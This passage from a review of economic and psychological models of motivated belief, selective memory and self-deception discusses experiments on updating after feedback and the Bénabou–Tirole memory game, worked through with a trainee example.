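| Hyland and Albarracin | The evidence counts for more, possibly too much, but the push from the wish stays the same |
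| Rigoli | It depends which mistake becomes more expensive |
| Thaler's product rule | None |

Under either of the first two models, if a fail leaves the trainee at 43% instead of the 27% she should reach, doubling every penalty on distortion halves the shift and takes her to about 35%. The entry for Hyland and Albarracin assumes that when mistakes have more serious consequences, she cares more about fitting the evidence, which raises α. If α starts equal to λ and then doubles, a trainee whose wish doubles her odds will fall to 16% after a fail, well below 27%. In this model, a stronger desire to be accurate can therefore make her less accurate.

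The product rule predicts no change because none of its terms depends on the stakes. A modeller could let φ fall as the stakes rise, but that would be an extra assumption. Thaler himself uses a different rule in *The Supply of Motivated Beliefs* (2023), where people trade the pleasure of a belief against payment for accuracy, so their answers differ from the Bayesian ones by a fixed amount. Under that rule, higher pay for accuracy would reduce the bias.

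Outside a laboratory, the harm from a mistake often rises with the wish to believe. A trainee who cares more about the job has more to lose by taking it if she can't do it, and probably also a stronger wish to believe that she can. Doubling both k and S leaves p + k/S unchanged, so people may not see themselves clearly even when the matter is important.

### Feedback on intelligence

Mobius and colleagues tested their model on students at a large private university. The students took a four-minute IQ test and estimated their chance of having scored in the top half, with a reward for honest answers. A robot then told them four times whether they had scored in the top half. Each time it was either "Wise Bob", who was always right, or "Joke Bob", who answered at random, so a report had a 75% chance of being correct. The students gave a new estimate after each report. Of the 1,058 who finished,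 the main analysis covers the 656 who changed their estimates at least once and never in the wrong direction.

These students gave good news a weight of 0.37 and bad news a weight of 0.30, where Bayes' rule requires 1 for both. The 224 of them who received two good reports and two bad ones ended 4.8 percentage points more confident, though the reports should have left their confidence unchanged. When the researchers included everyone else, both weights were lower but the gap remained.

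Underreaction was the much larger effect, but it might have had nothing to do with self-image. To find out, the researchers invited some of the students back a month later to judge a robot's score from the same kind of feedback. Students who had seen the same sequence of reports both times gave good news a weight of 0.79 and bad news 0.69 when judging the robot, compared with 0.43 and 0.33 when judging themselves. These students responded more weakly to news about themselves, but the gap between good and bad news was 0.10 in both cases. The comparison gives little reason to think that self-image caused the asymmetry, although it rests on only 160 changes of belief and could easily have missed a difference.

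Finally, the students could bid to learn for certain whether they had scored in the top half. On average they would pay about 17 cents to find out, but 9% would pay to avoid it. As the model predicts, the less confident students were more likely to avoid it. Eil and Rao found the same, but here chance partly determined who was confident, because the robot's errors were random and some students had received a harder version of the test. When the researchers used only these random differences in confidence, they got a similar but less certain estimate. This is better evidence than the truck drivers' requests for feedback, and both count against Köszegi's prediction that confident people are the ones who refuse to find out. The effect is modest. Raising a student's confidence from 27% to 73% made her about 5 percentage points more likely to accept the answer.

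Judging a robot differs from judging oneself in many ways besides self-image, so Drobner and Goerg kept the task the same and varied how much people cared about it. They gave 419 participants in Munich puzzles like those in an IQ test and asked them to estimate the probability that they had scored in the top half. After giving their estimates, participants read an article saying either that IQ tests predict income and health or that they are a poor measure of intelligence. Everyone then received two reports, each with a two-thirds chance of being right.

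Participants who had read that IQ matters gave good news a weight of 0.80 and bad news a weight of 0.48. For those who had read that it doesn't, the weights were 0.64 for good news and 0.62 for bad. In the first group, bad news also made people more likely to leave their beliefs unchanged or to raise them.

Applied to the trainee's test, and leaving aside small differences in how people weigh their priors, these weights would produce the following beliefs.

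| | After a pass | After a fail | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 0.86 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| Half weight for a fail | 0.86 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| Mobius and colleagues | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Drobner and Goerg, IQ matters | 0.82 | 0.44 | 0.65 |
| Drobner and Goerg, IQ doesn't matter | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.61 |

The last row shows why an average posterior above the prior does not prove vanity. The participants in that row gave good and bad news almost the same weight, but they underreacted to both. Underreaction alone moves a trainee who starts at 60% to a little above 60% on average, and one who starts at 40% to a little below 40%. To find a self-serving bias, an experimenter has to compare the weights given to good and bad news.

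Drobner and Goerg's formula only partly fits these results. It predicts that the article should raise everyone's final belief by the same amount, whatever reports they received. The estimated rise was 8.1 points for people with two good reports, 0.6 for those with one of each, and 3.7 for those with two bad ones. Only the first is clearly different from zero. A model with unequal weights would predict a larger rise among people who had received bad reports, but these figures do not suggest that either.

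### Why other experiments disagree

Experiments have not consistently found that people respond more strongly to good news than to bad. *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* (Qiao, 2026) lists Ertac (2011) and Coutts (2019) among the studies that found no asymmetry, a stronger response to bad news, or an effect that depended on the setting. In an experiment by Barron (2021), participants stood to win more money in one state of the world than in another. They updated roughly as Bayesians would and did not favour good news.

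Barron's participants had money at stake but not their self-image, which may explain why they stayed close to Bayes' rule. Drobner and Goerg's second group behaved similarly, even though the task was about their own ability, because the article had given them little reason to care. Thaler (2020), in *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning*, likewise found that people favoured good news about their own performance but not pleasant facts about the world. A model should therefore not apply the same bias to everything the agent would like to be true.

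Drobner (2022) found that participants favoured good news if they did not expect to learn the truth soon, but not if they expected to learn it immediately. Optimal expectations can explain this, because a flattering belief gives little pleasure if it will last only a few minutes. The product rule can account for timing only if the modeller makes the motive depend on it. As a precaution, Drobner and Goerg told their participants that they would not learn the truth during the experiment.

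Studies conflict on whether vague evidence makes distortion easier, as Kunda's work suggests it should. Engelmann and colleagues (2024) found wishful thinking when people faced a loss but not when they hoped for a gain, and found more of it when the evidence was ambiguous. Hu and Papadokonstantaki (2025) gave participants feedback about themselves and varied how much participants knew about its accuracy. The asymmetry was strongest when participants knew the accuracy exactly, and it disappeared when the accuracy was ambiguous.

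One possible explanation is that people become cautious about good news too when they don't know how far to trust a source. Qiao cites an experiment by Liang (2025) in which people responded less to reports of uncertain accuracy, especially when the news was good. A weaker response to good news would narrow the gap between responses to good and bad news, even if people were still making excuses for the bad. So a modeller who wants vagueness to increase bias should say whether the agent is unsure what the evidence shows or unsure how reliable it is.

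Qiao's own experiment suggests that the average can hide large differences between people. In each round, 193 students at Purdue University saw two carts, each holding an urn marked X and an urn marked Y. A computer secretly picked a cart and an urn and drew a ball, and the students judged from its colour how likely it was that the urn was an X. In one problem, X and Y were equally likely, and the chances of drawing a purple ball were these:

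| | Urn X | Urn Y |
|---|---|---|
| First cart | 70% | 25% |
| Second cart | 35% | 85% |

A purple ball therefore suggests X if it came from the first cart and Y if it came from the second. A Bayesian considers both possibilities and gives X a probability of 49%. Other people conclude that the ball came from the second cart, because that cart is more likely to produce a purple ball, and give X a probability of 29%.

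Now suppose they want the urn to be X, and this wish doubles the weight they give to X throughout. The Bayesian's answer rises from 49% to 66%. To the person who picks one explanation, the first cart now seems to fit better than the second, so she switches to it and her answer rises from 29% to 85%.

Qiao created the wish by paying students 20 extra tokens, worth about 13 cents, when the urn was an X. Overall, this raised their stated probability of X by only 1.7 percentage points. The increase was 8.4 points among students whose earlier answers suggested that they picked the best-fitting explanation, and 0.5 points among those who averaged. The first group was about 17% of the sample, roughly 33 people, though under a different statistical method it was about a third. The theory also implies a larger effect when the two explanations fit almost equally well. The estimates were in that direction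 but were not statistically significant.

If this carries over from money to self-image, experiments could disagree partly because some leave more room than others for a second explanation. A trainee who fails a test might think either that it was fair or that the examiner mixed up the papers. The second explanation makes only a small difference if she averages the two, but if she has to settle on one, a slight wish to believe the second could change her mind completely.

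Some of the negative results may be statistical accidents. The difference between weights of 0.37 and 0.30 is small, and an experiment needs many participants to detect it among people who underreact to everything. The difference can also be hidden if people underweight their priors. Suppose a trainee is 90% sure of herself but gives her prior log odds only 80% of their proper weight. After a fail she drops to 59% instead of 69%, and after a pass she rises to 96% instead of 97%. An experimenter who assumes that she uses her whole prior will conclude that she takes bad news too seriously, even though she gives good and bad news equal weight. Since people tend to start out overconfident, underweighting the prior could mask a real bias in favour of good news or even make it look like the opposite bias.

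People can also protect their self-image by playing down the test or their effort, which these experiments do not usually measure. The more bad reports Drobner and Goerg's participants received, the less important they said the test was. This could be reasonable, since someone with other evidence of her intelligence might conclude that the test was poor. But they also said that they had tried less hard than people who had the same score but received better reports by luck. The effect was strongest among those who had lowered their beliefs more than Bayes' rule required, and it was almost absent among the rest. If a participant accepts that she did badly but protects her self-image by deciding that the test was silly, an experimenter who asks only about her score will count her as unbiased, or even as too hard on herself.

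## Modelling the agent that forgets what it learned

A trainee who gives a failing result its full weight today may not recall it next month, when she has to make a decision. Her beliefs then will depend on what she still remembers and how she interprets the gaps in her memory.

### No failure comes to mind

Suppose the school writes only to trainees who fail. If the trainee passes, she gets no letter and always remembers this correctly. If she fails, she reads the letter, correctly lowers her confidence to 27%, and then puts the letter out of her mind three times in four. This is what happens to 100 trainees like her.

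| | Able | Not able | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed, no letter | 48 | 8 | 56 |
| Failed, forgot the letter | 9 | 24 | 33 |
| Failed, remembers the letter | 3 | 8 | 11 |

A month later, 89 of them can think of no failure, and 57 of these are able. A trainee who knows her own habits will therefore put her chance of being able at 57/89, or 0.64. Her average belief is

0.89 × 0.64 + 0.11 × 0.27 = 0.60

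which is her prior. But a trainee who takes silence for a pass will put her chance at 0.857, and then the average is

0.89 × 0.857 + 0.11 × 0.273 ≈ 0.79

Suppressing bad news raises average confidence only if agents fail to allow for the suppression. If they do allow for it, the 33 who forgot their letters are too confident by 0.37, while the 56 who really passed are underconfident by 0.22 because they can no longer be certain that their news was good. Across the two groups, these errors cancel out exactly.

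The averages don't show how many people end up thinking well of themselves. Even when everyone allows for forgetting, 89 of 100 trainees think they are probably able, but only 60 are.

It also matters that the school sends no letter to trainees who pass. If it wrote to everybody and the trainee never forgot good news, she would know that remembering no letter meant she had failed, and she would be back at 27%. An agent who understands herself can benefit from forgetting something only if doing so leaves no obvious gap in her memory.

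*Memory Manipulation* (Leung, 2026) proves the result about averages for an outsider, such as an advertiser or a politician, who makes some of a person's memories easier to recall than others. A Bayesian who knows the recall rates keeps the same average belief however the outsider does this. But if he doesn't know how many memories he has, the effect of the manipulation depends on that number. Someone with few memories may recall nothing favourable, take this as a bad sign, and become more sceptical. Someone with a great many will recall many favourable ones, and if the manipulation is strong enough, he can become almost certain of something false.

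### The memory game

In *Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation* (2002), Bénabou and Tirole ask why a person would want to forget bad news if her later self will see through the attempt. They model her earlier and later selves as two players who move in turn.

1. The earlier self receives bad news or no news. No news is good news.
2. If the news is bad, she chooses the probability m that she will remember it. There is a natural rate of recall, and moving away from it takes effort. She might rehearse her successes, avoid a critical colleague, or drink.
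3. The later self either remembers bad news or doesn't. She trusts any bad memory, because in this model people can lose memories but not invent them. If she has none, she uses Bayes' rule to work out how likely it is that there was no bad news.
4. She then decides whether to work at something that will pay off only if she is able.

Let q be the probability of no bad news. In step 3, the later self concludes that

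P(no bad news | no bad memory) = q / (q + (1 − q)(1 − m))

For the trainee, q is 0.56 and m is 0.25, so this comes to 0.63. Her confidence is then 0.63 × 0.857 + 0.37 × 0.273, which is the 0.64 from before.

In equilibrium, the earlier self chooses the best m given how her later self interprets silence, and the later self is right about m. The later self doesn't remember choosing m, so she has to infer it from her earlier self's incentives. Bénabou and Tirole answer the objection that she would remember trying to forget. They say she may well remember drinking a lot of wine that evening, but not how much of it she wanted for its own sake.

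### Why a weak-willed person gains from confidence

The earlier self wants to mislead her later self because the two disagree about effort. Like the smoker in Carrillo and Mariotti's model, the later self gives too much weight to the present when it is time to act. Confidence can correct for this by making the later reward look bigger.

Suppose the trainee will get a chance to do some extra work. It brings a reward of 100 much later if she is able and nothing if she isn't. The effort it takes, measured in the same units as the reward, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. When she decides whether to do the work, she will count the reward at only 60% of its value.

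After a fail, the work is worth 27 on average, so her earlier self wants her to do it whenever it costs less than 27. If she remembers the fail, she will do it only when it costs less than 60% of that, or 16, so she will pass up work that costs between 16 and 27. If she forgets the fail, she will do that work, but she may also do work that costs more than 27. How far above 27 she will go depends on how much she trusts her memory.

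| What the later self assumes | Confidence with no failure in mind | Works if the cost is below | Gain from forgetting a fail | Loss from overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She never forgets a fail | 0.86 | 51 | 0.60 | 2.92 |
| She forgets 77% of fails | 0.64 | 38 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| She forgets every fail | 0.60 | 36 | 0.60 | 0.38 |

Each row is an equilibrium if forgetting takes no effort. If the later self trusts her memory completely, forgetting a fail would make her far too confident, so the earlier self makes sure to remember it, and the trust is justified. If the later self assumes that she forgets every fail, remembering none encourages her only a little, so forgetting is safe and the earlier self does it every time. In the middle row, the gain and loss from forgetting are equal. The earlier self then does equally well however often she forgets, so she can forget 77% of the time,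 which is close to the habit the trainee started with.

The same person with the same will-power can therefore be honest with herself or in permanent denial, and even a modeller who knows everything about her preferences can't predict which. In this example, all three outcomes are possible if her will-power is such that she counts later rewards at between 48% and 62% of their value. She always remembers if she counts them at more than that, and always forgets if she counts them at less. A small change in will-power, or in how hard it is to forget, can make her memory much more selective.

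The trainee is worse off in denial. Before she knows her result, the extra work brings her 18.7 on average if she always remembers, and 15.1 if she always forgets her fails. Denial helps her slightly after a fail, but after a pass it makes her doubt herself and turn down work she should have done. Bénabou and Tirole show that denial is always harmful when every level of cost is equally likely, as it is here. She can still get stuck in it, and they suggest that a friend or therapist who remembers for her might help her out of it.

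In other circumstances, denial benefits the trainee. Suppose the work always costs 25. If she remembers a fail, she won't do it, although it would be worth 27. If she always forgets her fails, she will do it whatever her result was. She gains 2.3 after a fail and loses nothing after a pass, because she is later confident enough to work despite her doubts.

Good news can also weaken an agent's motivation. If a trainee only has to reach a pass mark, believing that she is very able may tempt her to stop studying, so her earlier self would rather she forgot a good result. This might explain why some strong students insist before every exam that their last mark was luck, a habit psychologists call defensive pessimism. An agent who only wants to think well of herself would never dismiss a good result. Experimenters could therefore distinguish that motive from the wish to keep herself working by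 comparing tasks in which ability makes effort more worthwhile with tasks in which it makes effort less necessary.

The game also works with ego utility in place of weak will. Suppose the trainee's pride is k times her confidence p, and she always forgets a fail. Each time, this raises her pride from 0.27k to 0.60k, so she is always tempted to forget. But if her later self knows she does this, her pride after a pass is also only 0.60k, instead of 0.86k. On average she gains nothing, and any effort she puts into forgetting is wasted. If her pride is k√p instead, she does gain a little on average, because forgetting every fail puts her back where she would have been without the test.

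### If she is only partly aware of it

Bénabou and Tirole accept that real people are probably not perfect Bayesians about their own memories. They add a number π for how far the later self allows for her forgetting, where 1 is full allowance and 0 is none:

P(no bad news | no bad memory) = q / (q + π(1 − q)(1 − m))

When π is one half, the trainee who remembers no failure puts her chance of being able at 0.72, and her beliefs average 0.67. She now violates the average-posterior rule, but by less than a trainee who makes no allowance for forgetting, whose beliefs average 0.79.

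They prefer to keep π well above zero, because somebody who constantly represses bad news will probably notice. Charles Darwin noticed that he forgot facts that went against his results more easily than favourable ones, so he wrote them down at once. If π is zero, self-doubt no longer spoils good news, and the model no longer has multiple equilibria. *Selective Memory Equilibrium* (Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack, 2024) takes the opposite approach. Its agent updates as if what she remembers were everything that happened.

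### The paradox of self-deception

Something in the trainee has to know which results are fails in order to suppress them and keep the passes. Yet the deception works only if she doesn't know what she has suppressed. If one person has to do both at once, she seems to need to know and not know the same thing. The psychologists Gur and Sackeim included this conflict in their 1979 definition of self-deception, in which a self-deceiver holds two contradictory beliefs, is unaware of one of them, and has a motive for being unaware of it.

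Bénabou and Tirole avoid the contradiction because, in their model, the earlier self knows about the letter and the later self doesn't. This explains forgetting well, but it doesn't explain how a trainee can deny that she failed while she is still holding the letter. Philosophers have mostly worried about the second case.

Jean-Paul Sartre raised the problem in *Being and Nothingness* (1943) against Freud's idea that a censor keeps some thoughts out of consciousness. Sartre objected that the censor must understand a thought to know to block it, so Freud had only moved the problem into the censor. Colby's neurotic computer program has the same difficulty, because it had to read a belief before it could disguise it. In Sartre's account of "bad faith", a person resolves from the start to be satisfied with weak evidence for what she wants to believe. A modeller could represent this with a single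 belief and a lower standard of proof for welcome conclusions, much like the unequal weights for good and bad news. In such a model, only the standard is hidden from the agent, who must not examine it too closely.

Donald Davidson thought the stronger cases made sense only if the mind was divided. In *Deception and Division* (1985), he imagines Carlos, who has good reason to think he will fail his driving test. This thought is painful, which gives him a motive to believe he will pass. On Davidson's account, Carlos can hold both beliefs as long as something keeps him from putting them together.

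Such a model must store two probabilities at once, say 0.27 and 0.86, and specify which controls what the agent says and which controls what she does. If the modeller can decide this after seeing the agent's behaviour, the model will fit anything. The mnemic neglect experiments give this kind of model some support, since people could recognise criticism that they had failed to recall. Eran Eldar proposes a recent version of the idea in a talk summarised in MathPsych's *Beliefs & Action Selection* (2026). Several processes in the mind compete to determine the agent's action, and a process that loses can still direct her attention towards evidence for the action it supports. Her beliefs then shift until she chooses that action.

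Alfred Mele denies that there is much of a paradox. In *Self-Deception Unmasked* (2001), he argues that ordinary self-deceivers neither hold contradictory beliefs nor intend to deceive themselves. Someone deceives herself if a wish makes her treat the evidence in a biased way and she ends up with a false belief that her evidence counted against. This is the simplest answer for a modeller because it needs no earlier self with a plan. The wish directly affects what she attends to, how she weighs it or what she recalls, as in Thaler's product rule. But the modeller then has no theory of how large the bias should be, and nothing in the model makes the bias shrink when mistakes become more harmful. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, by contrast, the earlier self weighs the risk of overconfidence whenever she gets bad news, though the habit of forgetting may still leave her worse off overall.

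Greenwald's 1988 answer is an analogy with junk mail. People throw away an envelope because of what is printed on it, without reading the letter. Similarly, a person can recognise that news looks unpleasant and drop it before working out what it means, so they can discard it while knowing much less about it than Sartre thought necessary. Modelling this requires two stages. The agent first takes a quick, unreliable glance at the news, then reads it in full only if nothing looked wrong.

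But the glance is also evidence. Suppose the school writes to everybody, and trainees, judging by the look of the envelope, throw away three-quarters of the letters that report a fail and a tenth of those that report a pass. Of the 39 or so trainees in 100 who throw their letter away, about 14 are able. A trainee who thought about what she had done should therefore lower her confidence from 60% to 36%. Greenwald explains how she can avoid the news without knowing it, but she must also avoid drawing the obvious conclusion from her own behaviour. The same is true of people who refuse to look when their refusal is a self-signal.

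### What people remember of their results

In Bénabou and Tirole's model, a person's later self can fail to recall bad news and still apply Bayes' rule perfectly. Experiments on memory therefore have to measure both what people recall and what they conclude from it.

*The Dynamics of Motivated Beliefs* (Zimmermann, 2020) tracked people's beliefs after they received feedback on an IQ test. Good feedback had a lasting effect on beliefs, but the effect of bad feedback had faded a month later. Memory changed in a similar way. People remembered their feedback accurately straight afterwards but not after a month, and those with poor results were more likely to say they couldn't recall them. Fudenberg and colleagues point out that participants had only three things to remember, and would have done better financially to give any answer other than that they couldn't recall.

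This pattern is hard to reconcile with a person who later accounts fully for her own forgetting. If good feedback leaves no distinct memory, she should come to doubt it, and its effect should fade too. If it does leave one, she should suspect that any feedback she can't recall was bad, so the effect of bad feedback shouldn't fade so much. She can avoid this inference only if she often forgets good feedback as well, because then a missing memory is only weak evidence that the feedback was bad.

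Zimmermann also found that the bias shrank when people had more to gain from accurate beliefs. That fits the memory game, in which the earlier self forgets less when overconfidence does more harm. Researchers who measure beliefs may therefore get different answers depending on how much they pay for accuracy. But Conlon (2024), in *Memory Rehearsal and Belief Biases*, argues that such results don't show that the original bias was strategic. People who know that their memory is poor may simply try harder, or write things down, when accuracy is rewarded.

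Chew, Huang and Zhao (2020), in *Motivated False Memory*, tested students on reasoning problems and later asked them how they had done on particular ones. Some remembered solving problems they had got wrong, and some even remembered solving problems they had never seen. Students who made these flattering errors tended to give more weight to immediate rewards, as one would expect if weak-willed people have the most to gain from confidence.

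False memories violate the assumption that people can lose memories but not invent them. If the trainee can invent a pass, remembering one no longer proves it happened, and a later self who knows this has to discount her good memories as well as her lack of memories. The average-posterior rule still holds if she discounts both correctly.

### Managers and their rankings

Outside the laboratory, people often get repeated feedback, which ought to reduce a Bayesian's overconfidence. Huffman, Raymond and Shvets (2022), in *Persistent Overconfidence and Biased Memory*, studied about 230 managers who each ran one store in a food and drink chain. Every quarter the firm ranked them on profit, sales growth, customer service and a senior manager's assessment, and sent each of them the complete ranking. The typical bonus was about 22% of basic pay. The researchers asked the managers to predict which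 fifth of the ranking they would be in at the end of 2015, and to recall their second-quarter result, which they had learned about two months earlier.

Compared with a statistical forecast based on their own past results, 48% of the managers were overconfident and 21% underconfident. On average, they placed themselves half a quintile too high. Managers with long experience were about as overconfident as the others, so it is unlikely that they had simply started out overconfident and not yet had time to correct it.

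The best-performing managers remembered their results accurately. Managers below the very top made large errors, mostly in their own favour. Random error could explain some of this bias, because a manager who ranked near the bottom has little room to err except upwards. But random error would also have made the best managers remember doing worse than they did, and this seldom happened.

The managers with the rosiest memories were also the most likely to make overconfident predictions. If they had known how their memories worked and allowed for it, those memories should not have made them overconfident. Huffman and colleagues also fitted models of learning to the data. A model of Bayesian managers with accurate memory didn't fit, even when it gave them whatever kind of private information best matched the data. When the researchers added biased memory, they could no longer reject the model.

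The link between memory and prediction is still only a correlation. A manager who is confident in his ability may guess that he did well last spring, in which case the confidence produces the memory. People do seem to fill gaps in this way. *'I would not have done that'* (Sawa, Cremer and colleagues, 2026) found, in three experiments with 500 participants in total, that people selectively forgot their unsuccessful guesses within minutes without being aware of it. The errors suggest that they reconstructed each guess partly from what they thought they would have decided and partly from what they would decide now. Someone who has since seen the right answer would then tend to "remember" choosing it, whether or not she cares about looking clever.

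### Forgetting without meaning to

Conlon avoids the problem of correlation by choosing what people think about. Participants listed nine classes from school or college, either four in which they had done well and five in which they had done badly, or the reverse. They then discussed three of the classes with a chatbot. Participants knew that a random draw determined whether these were all successes or all failures. A week later, they named as many of the nine as they could and estimated what share had been successes, with a reward for accuracy.

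| | Discussed successes | Discussed failures |
|---|---|---|
| Successes recalled | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| Failures recalled | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| Successes as a share of the classes recalled | 62.7% | 41.8% |
| Estimated share of successes on the list | 61.8% | 45.3% |

Participants recalled 72% of the classes they had discussed and 46% of the others, and they based their estimates almost entirely on what they remembered. The true share of successes was about half in both groups. Someone who remembered discussing three successes could have worked out why successes came to mind so easily and corrected for it, but hardly anybody seems to have done so.

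In Conlon's model, the resulting error is roughly

error ≈ (1 − s) × γ × Cov(attention, value)

where γ is how strongly thinking about an experience improves later recall, s is how far the person allows for this, and the last term is positive if she thinks more about good experiences than bad ones. If s is 1, her memory may be as biased as one likes and her beliefs will still be right. The experiment suggests that s is close to 0.

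When Conlon let people choose, 45% wanted to talk about successes and 10% about failures. More than half of those who chose successes said they liked thinking about them or didn't want to dwell on failures. Half the participants had just learned they would later earn money for accurate beliefs about the list, but this didn't change what they chose, and only about 3% of them mentioned any effect on their memory or beliefs. They were much closer to Mele's self-deceiver than to Bénabou and Tirole's calculating earlier self.

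The beliefs in this experiment were about a list, and the experimenter had asked people to fill half of it with failures, so nobody's self-image depended on the answer. People might think either more or less about the gaps in their memory when the subject is their own worth.

An agent who enjoys remembering her successes behaves differently over time from one who manages her beliefs. The first agent is most mistaken about the distant past, because she has had the longest time to revisit its best moments. If she is sure that her ability doesn't change, she will overestimate how well she will do in future. If she thinks it might change, she may compare her inflated memory of her early record with a more accurate picture of last month and conclude that she is getting worse.

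Learning the truth also affects the two agents differently. If a colleague shows the old letter to someone who arranged her memories to protect a pleasant belief, she loses that belief. Someone who only liked thinking about her successes has already had the pleasure, and seeing the letter will help her avoid some bad decisions.

Both kinds of agent also face reminders they didn't choose. A new failure tends to bring back similar earlier ones, which works against the wish to forget them. Maier and Quint (2025), in *The Interaction of Memory Imperfections*, combine the two tendencies in one model and find that the two can reinforce or offset each other, depending on how much effort a person puts into remembering. People who put in little effort rely more on what comes to mind easily, and can more easily use resemblance to find the memories they want.

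## Telling motivated avoidance from its look-alikes

In Conlon's experiment, chance decided which classes people talked about, and their beliefs became biased even though they weren't trying to protect anything. Other patterns that look like ego defence can appear in agents with no self-image to defend. A modeller who explains such a pattern by a motive will make wrong predictions when the topic, the stakes or the evidence changes, so she should first work out what the agent would do without that motive.

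### Most people above the median

Jean-Pierre Benoît and Juan Dubra showed in *Apparent Overconfidence* (2011) that most of a population can rate themselves above its median without anybody making a mistake. Suppose 100 trainees take an easy test. All 50 in the top half pass, and so do 30 of the 50 in the bottom half. Someone who passes should therefore think it 50/80, or 62.5%, likely that she is in the top half. The 20 who fail know they are in the bottom half. So 80% of the trainees correctly say that they are probably better than the median, and the average confidence across all 100 is 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5.

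The average-posterior rule limits this. If a share x of people each think it at least q likely that they are in the top share y, then xq cannot be more than y. For example, at most 40% of people can think they have an even chance or better of being in the top fifth. But almost everybody can think it slightly more likely than not that they are in the top half. Even Meyer's survey, in which all but two of about 100 employees rated themselves above the median, is within this limit.

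Asking each of Meyer's employees for the average percentile they expected to have would have been a stricter test. If they were all Bayesians who started from the same correct prior, their answers should have averaged 50. With two people at 45, the other 98 could average only 50.1, so typical answers of 60 or 70 would have ruled this out.

### Doubting the source

A confident person can distrust bad news about herself without being motivated to avoid it, simply because the news surprises her. Take a trainee who is 90% sure that she is able but doesn't know how good the test is. She thinks the test is equally likely to be sound, giving the right result 80% of the time, or worthless, passing everyone with probability one half. If she passes, Bayes' rule raises her confidence that the test is sound from 50% to 60%. If she fails, it lowers it to 34%. An observer would see her praise the test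 when she passes and criticise it when she fails, as someone avoiding bad news might.

Her beliefs about her ability give less reason for suspicion. A pass raises her confidence from 90% to 94% and a fail lowers it to 83%, so her average posterior is still 90%, and she gives both results the same weight. A trainee who was only 10% sure of her ability would distrust a pass instead. Each trainee distrusts the result she didn't expect, regardless of which result she wanted.

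Pilgrim, Sanborn and colleagues (2024), in *Confirmation bias emerges from an approximation to Bayesian reasoning*, describe how limited memory can turn this reasonable doubt into a real bias. After a fail, the trainee's beliefs about the test and her ability are connected, since she is less likely to be able if the test is sound. Keeping track of many such connections would take too much memory, so in their model, BIASR, people update both beliefs and then store them as if they were independent.

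This is what happens if the trainee keeps failing the same test:

| Fails so far | Bayes: she is able | Bayes: test is sound | BIASR: she is able | BIASR: test is sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 34% | 83% | 34% |
| 5 | 44% | 51% | 62% | 12% |
| 10 | 8% | 92% | 48% | 8% |

A worthless test would hardly ever fail someone ten times in a row, so the Bayesian trainee concludes that the test is sound and that she is not able. The BIASR trainee starts to doubt the test because she believes she is able, then forgets that this was her reason, so each new fail counts for less. She will accept the truth eventually, but for a long time she looks like someone in denial. Pessimists show the difference, because a trainee with the same kind of memory who started out only 10% confident that she was able would resist ten passes just as stubbornly.

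Bayesians with perfect memories can even change their beliefs in opposite directions after seeing the same evidence. Jern, Chang and Kemp worked out in 2014 when this can happen. As Pilgrim and colleagues explain, the evidence has to bear on more than one belief, and people have to differ on the other beliefs too. Suppose the same examiner fails two trainees. One thinks he is fair, and the other thinks he marks down anybody who might outshine him. The fail can lower the first trainee's confidence in their own ability and raise the second's.

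A mistaken prior can also make people look self-serving. Bénabou and Henkel cite theories in which people who start out with wrong beliefs about their ability keep taking credit for success and blaming circumstances for failure. They add that such a belief may itself be motivated if it is immovable.

### When a motive and a prior look the same

In *Biased Belief in the Bayesian Brain*, Ben Tappin and Stephen Gadsby argue that almost all the supposed evidence for motivated reasoning fits a Bayesian model under plausible assumptions. People tend to believe what they would like to be true, so when they dismiss an unwelcome report, it is hard to tell whether they are protecting a belief or just find the report hard to reconcile with what they already believe.

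Andrew Little has formalised the problem, and *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* (Little and Nunnari, 2025) builds on his version. Suppose one trainee has good reason to be 75% sure that she is able. Another has reason to be only 60% sure, but a wish doubles her odds before any evidence arrives, which also takes her to 75%. If both then use Bayes' rule, they will both be at 43% after a fail and 92% after a pass, and they will agree after any other series of results. An experiment that only gives them evidence therefore cannot distinguish them. It can detect a wish only if the wish affects how the person handles new evidence. Little and Nunnari consider a wish that changes only the starting belief less of a problem in the long run, because enough evidence will bring both trainees to the truth.

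In *Response to Ben Tappin and Stephen Gadsby*, Williams concedes that his earlier arguments against Bayesian models were poor. But he points out that one can adjust a Bayesian model to fit any data, so a good fit is not much of an achievement. He thinks we should ask whether the model is plausible. His main example is Eil and Rao's experiment, in which participants treated flattering and unflattering evidence differently, even though the experimenters had recorded the participants' priors. Some participants also paid to avoid learning more, and Williams isn't sure how a Bayesian would explain this.

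The first part of his reply is more convincing. Eil and Rao's participants knew how the experimenters had chosen each comparison, so a critic would have to explain why they doubted only the comparisons they lost. The second part is weaker because Köszegi's agent will pay to avoid information yet never violates Bayes' rule. Her motive affects only what she chooses to see. A modeller therefore needs separate evidence on whether an agent is Bayesian and whether it is motivated.

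### Designs that separate them

Recording people's priors stops an experimenter from mistaking a difference in starting points for a difference in updating. This helps only if the experimenter also knows how strong the evidence is, and that is rarely known for real political news. In *Bayesian or biased?*, Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) compared people's political beliefs with what an unbiased Bayesian would have concluded. They found that people who scored higher on a test of analytic thinking ended up closer to the Bayesian answer, contrary to one theory that clever people use their intelligence to defend their politics.

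Adding a neutral task, such as judging a robot's score, rules out mistakes that people make about any subject. The neutral task should differ from the personal one as little as possible, so Drobner and Goerg kept the same test and changed only how much people cared about it.

Experimenters can also assign a wish at random, by paying people more if one state turns out to be true. Since chance decides which state pays, the wish can't reflect anything people already knew. The results vary. According to Qiao, Mayraz found in 2011 that beliefs shifted towards the outcome that paid, and shifted further when people were more uncertain. Charness and Dave found in 2017 that people with a preferred state updated more like Bayesians overall, and Barron found no preference for good news. Rewards for accuracy can also hide a bias. A cautious participant who will be paid more if one state is true may overstate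 the chance of the other, so that she wins something either way.

Varying when people expect to learn the truth helps rule out plain errors of reasoning. Someone who is bad at probability should make the same mistakes whether they expect the answer in five minutes or never, but Drobner's participants favoured good news only when they didn't expect the answer soon.

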